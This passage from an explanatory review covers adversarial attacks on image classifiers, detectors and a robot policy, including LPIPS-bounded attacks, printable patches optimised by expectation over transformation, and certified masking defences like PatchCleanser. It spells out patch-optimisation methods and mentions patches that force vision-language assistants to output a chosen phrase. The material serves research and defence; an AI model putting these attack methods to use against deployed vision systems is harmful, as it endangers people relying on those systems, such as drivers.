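An attack under this limit can't just clip each pixel value, as PGD does. The stronger of the two attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues built maximises

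loss − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows outside it. If the result still exceeds the limit, the attack multiplies λ by ten and runs again.

In their human study, LPIPS tracked visibility much better than L2 did. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of image pairs that people called different. The researchers also trained a classifier on attacks limited by LPIPS and tested it against five other types of attack, including warping and recolouring. It withstood all five on 32.5% of images from a hundred ImageNet classes, compared with 12.3% after adversarial training with L2 and 0.5% with L∞. However, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.1% to 72.6%.

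However, LPIPS relies on a neural network, and attackers can fool neural networks. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used 12,227 comparisons in which people unanimously agreed on which of two distorted images was closer to a reference. They then altered the closer image slightly until the metric rated it as the more distant one. Every metric they tested, including LPIPS, was vulnerable. In one example, PGD reversed the LPIPS ranking with a typical change of about 2 levels out of 255, which is very hard to see.

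In these tests the metric exaggerated an invisible change, so an LPIPS limit could wrongly exclude some invisible attacks. The opposite error, giving a visible change a small distance, is worse for a defender. The human study by Laidlaw and colleagues gives some sign of this error. At an LPIPS limit of 0.5, people called 9% of image pairs different for one of their attacks and 27% for the other, although the first attack may not have reached the limit. The 27% is well above the 4.1% for identical pairs, though Laidlaw and colleagues describe the second attack as imperceptible. The second attack reduced their most robust ImageNet classifier to 2.4% accuracy.

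### Imperceptible within a tolerance

Some attacks drop the limit on pixel values altogether and instead recolour a photograph or redraw it with an image generator. Papers often present the results as natural-looking, but few test this carefully. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, set out a definition that one can test. Like Borji's 2022 definition, it requires that people still give the altered image x′ the label of the original x, while the model, which labelled x correctly, gives another. It adds that people's average ratings of altered and original images may differ by no more than a tolerance Δ:

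|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ

R is a rating from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and E is the average. Fazlija and colleagues set Δ at 0.2. They based this on how much the average rating of real photographs varied when they repeatedly drew smaller groups from their participants. If real photographs average 0.9, altered ones must average between 0.7 and 1.1.

The usual statistical test looks for a difference, but failing to find one does not show that the gap is small, because a small study can miss a difference for lack of data. For example, if the measured gap is 0.1 and the uncertainty runs from −0.3 to 0.5, the gap is not significant but could easily be larger than 0.2. Fazlija and colleagues therefore use an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data rule out gaps larger than 0.2 in either direction.

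They applied it to six attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifier. The first three in the table recolour images, and the others use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. After tests of colour vision, comprehension and attention, 346 people completed the study. Each rated 50 real and 50 altered images one at a time, without being shown which original each altered image came from.

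| Attack | Success against the model | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

None of the six attacks came close to passing. AdvPP had the smallest gap, but it was still more than five times the tolerance, and AdvPP seldom fooled the model. Natural Color Fool fooled the model most often and was the easiest to spot.

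The study's ratings of real photographs serve a similar purpose to a false-alarm rate, which it lacks. These ratings averaged around 0.9 to 1.0 in the first four experiments in the table, but dropped to 0.59 for AdvPP and 0.72 for ACA. When the attacks were subtler, people also became more suspicious of real photographs.

The result may somewhat overstate how noticeable the attacks are. A robust classifier forces an attacker to make larger changes, and Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that the images in the original papers look less altered. Their participants were also fairly young (median age 29) and used their own screens. But the gaps are so large that these limitations probably don't change the conclusion.

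A combined score from eight automatic measures would have given a very different answer, with Natural Color Fool first. Fazlija and colleagues also compared 15 measures, including LPIPS, with the ratings of individual images. The most consistent, TOPIQ, rarely reached a correlation above 0.3. This doesn't directly contradict the correlation of 0.94 that Laidlaw and colleagues found, because they averaged over all the images for each attack and strength, which hides differences between images, and their viewers also saw the original. A measure can therefore rank attacks well but be a poor guide to whether a particular picture will look odd.

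OpenAI's GPT-4o was a better first check for some attacks. It rated about 90% of the images from the first four attacks in the table as modified, and about 4% of the real images as not real. But it identified only 29% of the AdvPP images as modified, and people also found those the hardest to spot.

A change to a picture can affect a model more or less than it affects a person. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) changes pictures so much that a person would no longer recognise them, but a model still labels them correctly. Adversarial training did not make these attacks less successful.

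### What "imperceptible" can fairly mean

A paper that reports only a norm limit has not shown that its attack is imperceptible. Calling an attack imperceptible is reasonable for the smallest changes, such as 2/255, where people did little better than with identical pairs. At 8/255, the results depend too much on the images and the task to support a general claim, and at 16/255 people can often see the noise.

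The word also covers two claims. Calling a change indistinguishable requires evidence that people comparing the original and altered images answer "different" about as often as they do for two identical images. Attacked images can be called non-suspicious if people without the originals rate them like real photographs, within a tolerance chosen in advance. The definition by Fazlija and colleagues captures this second claim, but only on average. A collection could meet it with a few obviously altered pictures, so papers should also report how the ratings vary from image to image.

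For either claim, readers need to know how often people flagged clean images and what instructions they were given. All of these studies asked people to look for differences or modifications. Someone scrolling through photographs would presumably notice less, so passing such a test is a demanding standard, and an attack that fails might still go unnoticed in ordinary use. The test is also inexpensive. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of a full study at about £215 per attack.

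## How a localised patch is made and how well it works

An adversarial patch replaces part of an image outright instead of adding faint noise to all of it. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, give the formula that most patch attacks share:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here x is the original image and δ holds the pixel values of the patch. The mask m is 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ means multiplying two arrays entry by entry. The formula replaces the original pixels with the patch where the mask is 1 and leaves all other pixels unchanged.

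Norm-bounded attacks use x′ = x + δ instead, with a small cap on the size of δ. Suppose one pixel value in the original image is 200. With a cap of 8, added noise can change it to anything from 192 to 208. A patch whose value at that point is 30 sets it to 30, whatever the original value was.

The patch covers part of the object, so the attacker can print it and stick it on without knowing what is underneath. Added noise has to combine with the existing pixels, which is much harder to arrange outside a computer. The optimisation hardly changes, except that the attacker keeps only the gradient entries inside the mask.

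The formula is still standard. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use it in *CertMask* to define the attacks their defence must withstand. They let the attacker place any pattern anywhere in the image, and on ImageNet they test patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels. In a 224 × 224 image, a square patch covering 2% measures about 32 × 32 pixels.

### One patch for many scenes

An attacker can optimise δ for one image and one position, but then needs a new patch for every picture. In 2017, Brown and colleagues wanted a single patch that would work in scenes they had never seen. They defined a patch application operator, A(p, x, l, t), which applies a transformation t such as a rotation or a change of size to the patch p, and then pastes the result at location l in the image x. They looked for the patch

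p̂ = argmaxₚ E [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where ŷ is the label the attacker wants, such as "toaster", and E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. This kind of averaging is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. Athalye and colleagues had introduced it to make 3D-printed objects that classifiers mislabel from many angles.

Nobody can compute the average over every possible scene, so the attacker samples from it:

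1. Pick a random photograph, location, rotation and size.
2. Rotate and resize the patch, and paste it into the photograph.
3. Run the classifier and record the logarithm of the probability it gives to "toaster".
4. Use backpropagation to find how each pixel of the patch affects that number.
5. Adjust the patch to raise the number, and start again with a new random scene.

Each gradient partly reflects the particular photograph and the patch's position in it. A change that helps only when a dark chair stands to the left of the patch will have no effect in the next scene, or will weaken the attack. Over thousands of scenes, these scene-specific effects mostly cancel, while changes that help in almost every scene add up.

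The logarithm also favours patches that work in every scene. Suppose one patch gives "toaster" a probability of 0.99 in nine scenes out of ten and 0.001 in the tenth, while another gives it 0.6 in all ten. The first patch has the higher average probability, 0.89 against 0.6. But its average log-probability is −0.70, compared with −0.51 for the second, so the second patch scores better.

Averaging prepares a patch only for the kinds of variation the attacker includes. Brown and colleagues advise keeping their printed sticker within 20 degrees of upright.

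### The toaster sticker

Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. In the white-box single-model test, they optimised and tested a patch on the same network. In the white-box ensemble test, they optimised one patch on all five networks and averaged its success across them. In the black-box test, they optimised a patch on four of the networks and tested it on the fifth. They used a photograph of a real toaster as a control, since a classifier might reasonably label any picture containing a toaster "toaster".

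For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random locations in 400 random test images, enough to measure a 90% success rate to within about three percentage points. They reported the results only as curves. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) gives the size needed for about 90% success in the white-box setting as roughly 10% of the image, which is a square of about 71 × 71 pixels in a 224 × 224 image.

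The toaster photograph did much worse than the optimised patches, so the patches don't work simply by showing the classifier a toaster. However, Karmon and colleagues point out that the patches resemble their target class to some extent.

Brown and colleagues then printed a patch on an ordinary colour printer. VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the patch on the table, it labelled a new photograph as "toaster" with 99% confidence. This shows that a patch can survive printing and photography, but one demonstration does not establish a success rate. The attack was also white-box, because VGG16 was one of the five networks on which they had optimised the patch.

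The sticker worked less well against Demitasse, another developer's image-recognition app for phones. It had some effect only when it filled a significant part of the picture. Brown and colleagues suggest this may be because they had not restricted the patch to colours that a printer reproduces well. The app also ran a model they had not used to make the patch, which could explain the weaker result too. The test can't separate the two explanations.

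### Smaller patches away from the object

Karmon and colleagues tested how small a patch could be if it did not have to be printed. They attacked Inception v3 with a patch of 42 × 42 pixels, or about 2% of the image. They placed it near the corners, where it was unlikely to cover the main object. If the label changed, it was therefore probably not because the patch hid that object.

Raising the target's score is not enough if the original label's score stays higher. Their loss therefore has two parts, one to raise the logit Z of the target class t and one to lower the logit of the original class s:

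maximise Zₜ(x′) − Zₛ(x′)

Under softmax, this difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If the target's logit is 3 and the original's is 12, the original label is about 8,100 times as probable. If the patch moves them to 10 and 7, the target becomes about 20 times as probable as the original. Karmon and colleagues found that the search was faster with logits than with probabilities.

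Karmon and colleagues made two kinds of patch. For patches in what they call the image domain, they clipped every value to the range from 0 to 1 after each step, so the result is a valid picture. Patches in the network domain may have values outside that range, which no image file or camera could produce. They compare such a patch to "shining a very bright flash-light into someone's eye". It shows how the network behaves, but nobody could carry out this attack with a sticker.

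Karmon and colleagues began with network-domain patches, each made for one image, one target label and one location. The search stopped when the target reached 90% confidence or after 10,000 steps. They report the number of trials inconsistently, describing 100 combinations, then success on 79% of 110, and later 75 successes out of 100. If the target only had to rank first, success rose to 91%, and some label other than the original ranked first in 98% of cases.

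These patches were fragile. When Karmon and colleagues moved one by a single pixel, the network went back to the original label with high confidence. A patch also failed when they moved it to another image, unless they copied a wide border of the original image along with it.

To make reusable patches, they picked a random image from a set of 100 and a random location at every step, much as Brown and colleagues had, but without rotating or resizing the patch. They made patches for 14 target classes and pasted each into the bottom right corner of 100 new images.

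| Result on new images | Network domain | Image domain (valid pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Target ranked first with at least 90% confidence | 43% | 28.3% |
| Target ranked first | 89% | 74.1% |
| Original label no longer ranked first | 100% | 78.9% |

The 74.1% figure for valid pixels is the one to compare with other attacks. When such a patch changed the label, it produced the label the attacker wanted in about 94% of cases.

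Results varied widely around the average, depending on both the target class and the original class. On pictures of bananas, the "baseball" patch gave its target an average probability of 0.98, while the "volcano" patch gave its target only 0.06. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a class with a distinctive local texture, like a baseball, may be easier to imitate in a small square than one that depends on the overall shape of a scene. On pictures of academic gowns, the "baseball" patch reached only 0.18, and none of the other thirteen patches exceeded 0.02.

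### Area, reuse and access to the model

A patch can be very small if the attacker makes it for a single picture. Brown and colleagues cite an attack that fools a classifier on most CIFAR-10 pictures by changing one of their 1,024 pixels. Karmon and colleagues put its success rate at about 70%, or between 20% and 30% when the attacker wants a specific label. But the best pixel differs for each picture, and CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny.

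In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) added a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image, to ordinary ImageNet photographs. They had full access to the network and optimised each patch for one photograph and one position. The patches made ResNet-50 give a wrong label for 30.6% of photographs and the attacker's chosen label for 7.4%. They hardly worked on other photographs or networks.

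At the other extreme, a patch must work on networks the attacker has never seen. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) provides ten such patches so that developers can test their models without optimising their own. Each patch measures 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, and has its own target class, such as "banana" or "electric guitar". The researchers optimised each patch on three older networks at once (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet), using random positions and random rotations of up to 22.5 degrees. They then pasted the patches into 5,000 images and tested 127 models.

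The table compares the rates at which these attacks produced the chosen label.

| Attack | Share of image | Where the patch has to work | Access to the model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 0.5% | One image, one position | White-box | 7.4% |
| Karmon and colleagues, valid pixels | 2% | New images | White-box | 74.1% |
| Pintor and colleagues, same three networks | 5% | New images, positions and rotations | White-box | 25.6% to 61.0% |
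| Pintor and colleagues, three unseen networks | 5% | New images, positions and rotations | Black-box | 1.7% to 10.6% |
| Brown and colleagues | About 10% | New images, positions, rotations and sizes | White-box | About 90% |

The studies used different networks, so the table can't show exactly how much more area a patch needs to meet each extra requirement. It does show why a larger patch isn't always more successful. The patches of Pintor and colleagues cover more than twice the area of those in *LaVAN*, but they had to fool three networks at once and work at different angles. *LaVAN* tested its patches upright in one corner, and they had to fool only one network.

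Patches lose the most effectiveness when the attacker has no access to the model. The patches of Pintor and colleagues still caused many mistakes on unseen networks, but the attacker mostly lost control over which wrong label the network chose. On GoogLeNet, for example, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 46.9%, but only 9.0% of the images received the target label. The target was among GoogLeNet's five highest-ranked labels for 32.6% of the images, so the patch often raised the target's rank without making it the top label.

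### Tests on newer classifiers

The classifiers in the early tests were convolutional networks, which build their description of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which cut the image into square tiles, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and use a mechanism called attention to set how much each tile affects the others.

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested the ready-made patches from *ImageNet-Patch* on ten classifiers, including the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny. In *STRAP-ViT*, Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also attacked ViT-B/16 and a classifier built on DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabelled images. But they had full access to the networks and optimised patches against them using the method of Brown and colleagues. Their smallest patch was 40 × 40 pixels, or 3.2% of the image.

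| Study | Classifier | Patch made on | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Agarwal | ResNet-50 | Other networks | 82.7% | 60.9% |
| | ViT-B/16 | Other networks | 85.1% | 82.7% |
| | Swin-Tiny | Other networks | 85.7% | 83.7% |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | The same network | 80.5% | 3.6% |
| | DINOv2 | The same network | 83.8% | 7.2% |

The transformers' resistance in the first three rows is mostly to patches made for other networks. The ready-made patches caused ViT-B/16 to output the target label on 0.71% of images and Swin-Tiny on 0.67%, compared with 46.11% for ResNet-18, one of the networks Pintor and colleagues used to make them. Patches made for a transformer reduce its accuracy almost to nothing, even though they are smaller than the ready-made ones.

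The exact figures from Chattopadhyay and colleagues should be read with some caution. They proposed a defence, and its improvement looks larger when the attack on the undefended network is strong. One of their tables also contains an impossible accuracy of 100.3%. Still, the drop in accuracy is so large that modest errors wouldn't change the conclusion, and it occurred with two transformers and several kinds of patch. With a 50 × 50 patch, the accuracy of ViT-B/16 was 1.2%.

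Transformers and convolutional networks are hard to compare for vulnerability because newer networks also differ in their training. Gu and colleagues therefore trained a small transformer, DeiT-small, and a convolutional network, ResNet-50, in the same way. One optimised 16 × 16 patch fooled the transformer on 61.5% of photographs and ResNet-50 on 30.6%. Two patches fooled the transformer on 95.4% and ResNet-50 on 59.3%.

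The transformer was more vulnerable than ResNet-50 partly because Gu and colleagues lined up the patch with one of its tiles. When they placed the patch without regard to the tiles, success against the transformer fell to 47.9%, still higher than against ResNet-50. Shifting a finished patch by one pixel left it with almost no effect on either network, as in *LaVAN*. Shifting it by exactly one tile preserved some of the effect on the transformer, with a success rate of 8.43%. Swin, a transformer that applies attention within smaller areas, was about as robust as convolutional networks, so vulnerability depends on the transformer's design.

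Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, reported that patches hid people from four transformers in 40.04% to 99.97% of images. The newest, based on DINOv3, missed people in 65.17%. The patches covered 30% to 60% of the image, so a square of any kind that large could hide enough of a person to cause some of these mistakes. The researchers did not test random noise of the same size, so the results don't show how much the patches' design contributed. The classifiers also only had to decide whether a person was present.

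The position of a patch also strongly affects how often it works. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, pasted the *ImageNet-Patch* patterns into 50,000 images at every second pixel position and counted any wrong label as a success. At random positions, the "plate" patch fooled ResNet-50 on 39% of the images it had classified correctly, but for 84% of images, at least one position worked.

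Finding the best position for each image this way takes thousands of trials, which someone with a real sticker can't make. A quicker method uses separate software to mark the pixels belonging to an object, then puts the patch where those marks are strongest. This raised success from 39% to 46% without any access to ResNet-50. However, a patch on top of the object also hides part of it, and Kimhi and colleagues did not compare it with a plain square in the same place. They also tested patches of 10 × 10 pixels, and found a position that worked for about 70% of images. They give the area of these patches as 2%, but it is 0.2% of a 224 × 224 pixel image.

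Adversarial training against small perturbations gives only partial protection. Kimhi and colleagues found that a randomly placed "plate" patch fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 36% of images, compared with 39% for an ordinary ResNet-50. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, three adversarially trained networks gave the target label at most 0.5% of the time, but their accuracy still fell by 13 to 16 percentage points. This training seems better at stopping attackers from choosing the label than at preventing mistakes, at least when the patches were made on other networks.

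Ordinary image noise can make a patch more effective. When Kumar and Agarwal added random noise of the kind that cameras produce, the rate at which ResNet-50 gave the target label rose from 7.04% to about 30%. For ViT-B/16, it rose from 0.71% to at most 5.70%. Accuracy also fell sharply, but they list no accuracies for noise without a patch, so it isn't clear how much of the fall the patches caused. The target-label rate is better evidence of the patches' effect, since noise alone would rarely lead a classifier to one particular label out of many.

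### Printed patches and working products

A printed patch has to work not only against new backgrounds but also after the printer has changed its colours, and when the camera sees it from different distances and angles and in different light. *AdvScene* (2026) describes EOT as still the common way to prepare for this, with brightness and perspective added to the random changes. Many attackers also penalise colours that printers can't reproduce and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Cools and colleagues also simulated creases in clothing, although they measured success by pasting the patches into digital images.

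These methods help to make a patch, but they don't show how often it will work once it is in place. *AdvScene* stresses that the patch stays fixed while the camera moves, so its success depends on the route, the distance and the surroundings. A few successful photographs can't cover all these conditions.

Researchers have also attacked models that connect images with text. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents a reusable patch for infrared cameras. OpenAI's CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, recognised people in the unaltered example images with confidence above 96%. With the patch, it gave labels such as "zebra" and "frisbee". These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the patch works. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) describes patches that make assistants such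 as LLaVA-1.5 produce a chosen phrase, for example "I am sorry", even though the attacker sees only the model's answers.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four commercial car models from leading brands against published attacks that use stickers to hide traffic signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One attack worked every time against a particular function of one system, so the attacks are a real danger to some cars but not all. The cars use detectors, which have to locate a sign as well as name it, so the results don't translate directly to image classifiers.

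Part of the explanation may lie outside the neural network. Wang and colleagues found that the cars commonly store a detected sign until they have passed it. To hide the sign, the sticker therefore has to work every time the system checks for signs. A sticker that worked 90% of the time would hide the sign throughout the approach only about 12% of the time if the system made 20 independent checks. An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once.

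## Why a small region can decide the label, and what masking can guarantee

A patch that covers 2% of a photograph often leaves the object that gave the picture its label in plain view. Brown and colleagues attributed the change of label to how developers train classifiers. A photograph may show several objects, but ImageNet gives it only one correct label, so the network has to learn which item is the most "salient" and report that one. On this view, a patch works because optimisation makes it much more salient to the network than any real object.

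Brown and colleagues did not measure salience. Their best evidence is that their control, a photograph of a toaster, performed poorly. This fits the salience hypothesis, but it also fits any other account in which optimisation finds stronger patterns than photographs contain. Without a separate measure of salience, the hypothesis is close to circular, because the only sign that the patch is the most salient item is that the network outputs the patch's label.

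The hypothesis leads to one testable prediction. Object detectors mark and name every object they find instead of choosing one, so Brown and colleagues expected a detector to label a toaster patch as a toaster and handle the rest of the picture normally. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) later made patches that stopped DETR, a transformer-based detector, from finding the other objects in the scene. DETR's mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, fell below 3%. This doesn't strictly refute the prediction, because they optimised their patches to disrupt the detector and not to resemble a toaster. But it shows that a small region can spoil a model's output elsewhere in the picture even when the model doesn't have to pick one object.

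### Where the gradient points

Karmon and colleagues tested the salience claim by altering a misclassified patched image until the network gave the original label again. They changed all the pixels in small gradient steps, then added up the absolute changes at each pixel. If the patch were by far the most salient thing in the picture, one might expect most of the change to fall within it. In a second version, the steps moved the image away from the patch's target label instead of towards the original one.

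In one example, a patch made the network label a killer whale "baseball". The repair changed the patch considerably, but it also strengthened features along the whale's body. In another, the network labelled a sports car "iPod" with 98% confidence, and the repair changed the front of the car but barely altered the patch.

To measure this more widely, they repaired all the images from their test of reusable patches, which had a 42 × 42 patch in the bottom right corner. For each image, they found the 42 × 42 window with the largest total change and checked whether it overlapped the patch. For patches made of valid pixel values, the window overlapped the patch in 5.4% of cases when the repair moved towards the original label and 5.2% when it moved away from the target. For patches with values outside the valid range, the figures were 0.15% and 0.13%.

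A window placed at random would overlap a patch in that corner about 2.7% of the time. The repair therefore overlapped the patches with valid pixels about twice as often as chance would predict, and the others much less often. Part of the reason is probably that the main object is seldom in a corner.

Despite these results, the patch may still have contributed a lot to the wrong label, because a gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change, not how much a region contributes in total. Suppose a patch adds min(10, u) points to the score for "toaster", and u is 30. Lowering u to 29 doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero, but covering the patch would remove all 10 points. A repair by small steps would leave this patch unchanged and strengthen the whale instead.

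Karmon and colleagues also knew that the patch had caused each error, because the network had given the original label before they added it and they had changed nothing else. Their test does show that a defender can't reliably find a patch by looking for the region with the strongest gradient.

### Pooling and attention

Later explanations focus on how a network combines information from different parts of an image. A typical convolutional classifier computes features at each position of a coarse grid, averages them across the grid, and turns the averages into class scores. This averaging, a form of pooling, does not limit how much one position can contribute.

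Take a grid of 7 × 7 positions. Suppose 45 of them each give 2 points to "dog", and the four under a patch each give 40 points to "toaster". The averages are

dog: (45 × 2) / 49 ≈ 1.8

toaster: (4 × 40) / 49 ≈ 3.3

The patch changes the label from "dog" to "toaster" by affecting 8% of the positions. If the network capped each contribution at 5 points, the average for "toaster" would fall to 0.4 and the label would stay "dog".

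In a real network, a patch can usually affect features at more positions than the ones directly under it, because the features at each position depend on a wider area of the image, called the receptive field. This area is large in deep networks. *PatchGuard*, by Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, uses small receptive fields so that a patch can corrupt features at only a few positions, then masks suspicious features before combining the rest.

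The evidence for the pooling account is mostly indirect and comes from such defences. PatchGuard and an earlier defence, Clipped BagNet, can both use BagNet, a convolutional network with small receptive fields, but PatchGuard masks features while Clipped BagNet limits their size. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that Clipped BagNet could guarantee the right label on 7.1% of ImageNet pictures against any square patch covering 2% of the image, and PatchGuard on 26.0%. How a network combines local features therefore makes a large difference to what a defender can prove. This comparison doesn't show that averaging explains most of the success of ordinary patches. Testing that would require changing only the pooling rule and repeating the attacks.

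Vision transformers combine information through attention. For each tile of the image, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of tile i with the key of every tile j to decide how much of each tile's value to use:

weight of j for i = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √d)

Here q and k are the queries and keys, and d is their length. The exponential can give one tile nearly all the weight. In an image with 196 tiles whose keys all match a query equally well, each tile gets 0.5% of the weight. If one tile's score rises by 5, its weight becomes 43%, and if it rises by 10, its weight becomes 99%.

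To dominate the whole image, a patch has to do this for most queries at once. Lovisotto and colleagues found that this can be easy because queries often lie close together and far from the keys. Moving one key towards the queries raises its score with almost all of them.

They first tested the idea on artificial data where an attacker could change only one tile. The attack counted as a success if at least 95% of the queries gave that tile at least 99% of their weight. It needed a smaller change when the network's weights were larger, when the queries and keys had more entries, and when the average input was further from zero. Trained transformers tend to meet these conditions. For example, the matrix that compares queries with keys in the first layer of ViT-B could stretch an input by a factor of up to 61, compared with about 0.8 before training. For DeiT-B the factor was 175.

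Ordinary gradient attacks make little use of this weakness. In the transformers that Lovisotto and colleagues examined, the part of the gradient passing through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the part passing through the values. They therefore optimised patches to raise the attention scores directly, before the exponential step. When the attacker had full access to the model and the patch position was fixed, patches covering 0.5% of the image cut the ImageNet accuracy of some vision transformers to as low as 0%.

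This also supports the caution about the repair test, because attention weights can determine which part of an image a network uses and still have a very small gradient. Karmon and colleagues used a convolutional network, so attention can't explain their result, and it can't be the general explanation of why patches work.

### An ordinary picture used as a patch

The toaster control suggests that a patch needs optimisation to work well, but a test on a robot suggests that it does not. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) attacked π0.5, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. They optimised a single patch for all ten simulated tasks and compared it with an ordinary, unoptimised picture of a robot gripper. Each patch appeared in the camera image for either three or ten periods of ten frames.

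| Patch in the camera image | Tasks completed, three periods | Tasks completed, ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised pattern | 46.8% | 26.0% |
| Picture of a gripper | 30.4% | 4.4% |

Without a patch, the robot completed 54.4% of its tasks. The gripper picture therefore lowered that rate about three times as much as the optimised patch did when each appeared for three periods.

The comparison is not entirely direct, because Horiba and colleagues optimised the first patch to make one component of the robot's movements deviate from the correct value, not to make the task fail. A patch optimised for failure might have outperformed the gripper. They tried white, black and random-noise squares only to test their attack detector, so it isn't clear how much of the damage came simply from covering part of the scene.

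A gripper may work better on a robot than a toaster works on a classifier because a robot that steers by camera has to find its own gripper in the image for every movement. A second gripper gives it false information about that, while a toaster on a table is just one more object. If this is right, an attacker who knows the task can sometimes choose an effective picture without computing any gradients.

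An attack can therefore be dangerous without optimisation. Both attacks replace a confined region with content chosen to make the model fail, and they differ in how the attacker finds that content. The name "adversarial patch" is still worth reserving for optimised patterns, because they can do things that no known photograph does, such as making a classifier label almost any scene a toaster. But a defence that recognises only optimised-looking patterns would miss the gripper.

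The experiment also bears on a suggestion by Karmon and colleagues that the network may fail to detect the patch. Horiba and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to detect the optimised patch from π0.5's internal activations. It succeeded 82% to 85% of the time, with false alarms below 1%, so the activations contained a clear sign of the patch. The researchers also found an internal feature that tracked the patch's presence. In the test with the gripper picture, they trained the detector on that picture and weakened the feature whenever the detector raised an alarm. With three periods of exposure, this increased task completion from 30.4% to 46.4%, so part of the patch's effect depended on that feature. The method did not help when the optimised patch stayed in view for the whole task.

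### Covering the patch step by step

Unlike faint noise over a whole image, a patch leaves the rest of the image clean, so a defender can remove the attack by covering the whole patch, whatever its pattern. But the defender doesn't know where the patch is, or whether there is one.

The PatchCleanser defence deals with this by covering many places in turn. The defender first chooses the largest patch to protect against, p pixels on a side, and the number of masks along each side of the image, k. For an image n pixels wide, the spacing s between masks and the width m of each mask are

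s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉

m = p + s − 1

The brackets mean rounding up. For a 224 × 224 image, a 32 × 32 patch (2% of the area) and six masks along each side, the spacing is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 in each direction, which makes 36 square masks.

Wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 63. A patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 63, so the first mask just covers it. A patch that starts at pixel 33 falls inside the second mask, and the same holds for the other masks in both directions.

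Now suppose that an attacker has put a patch on a photograph of a dog and the classifier answers "cat".

1. PatchCleanser makes 36 copies of the photograph, each with one mask, and classifies them. If all the labels agreed, it would return that label. Suppose instead that 34 copies give "cat", one gives "dog" because its mask covers the whole patch, and one gives "fox" because its mask covers part of it.
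2. It then takes each copy that disagrees with the majority and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. The "dog" copy no longer contains any of the patch, and all its double-masked versions still give "dog". PatchCleanser accepts this label and returns it.
3. The "fox" copy still contains part of the patch. One of the second masks covers the patch completely, and that version gives "dog". Its versions therefore disagree, and PatchCleanser rejects "fox".

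If no disagreeing copy passes the second round, PatchCleanser returns the majority label. A simple vote in the first round would have returned "cat", because the attacker controls most of the copies.

### What the certificate guarantees

The guarantee applies only to test images that pass a check. The defender takes a clean image with a known label and runs the classifier on it with every pair of masks, including pairs that use the same mask twice. With 36 masks, there are (36 × 37) / 2 = 666 such pairs. If the classifier gives the right label for all of them, the image is certified.

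For a certified image, PatchCleanser returns the right label for every square patch up to p pixels wide, at any position and with any content. This holds even if the attacker knows the model's parameters and how the defence works. The proof relies on the fact that once a mask covers the patch, the attacked image is identical to the clean image with the same mask. This rules out each way of returning a wrong label:

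- **All 36 copies agree on a wrong label.** This can't happen, because at least one mask covers the patch, and certification showed that the clean image with that mask gets the right label.
- **A disagreeing copy with a wrong label passes the second round.** One of the second masks covers the patch, so at least one double-masked version gets the right label and breaks the agreement.
- **PatchCleanser falls back on a wrong majority label.** In that case, the copy whose mask covers the patch disagrees with the majority and has the right label. All its double-masked versions are right too, so PatchCleanser would already have returned that label.

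Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass this check. It is a lower bound on accuracy under patch attack (*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, 2023). An image that fails may still be safe, because failing only means that the proof doesn't apply.

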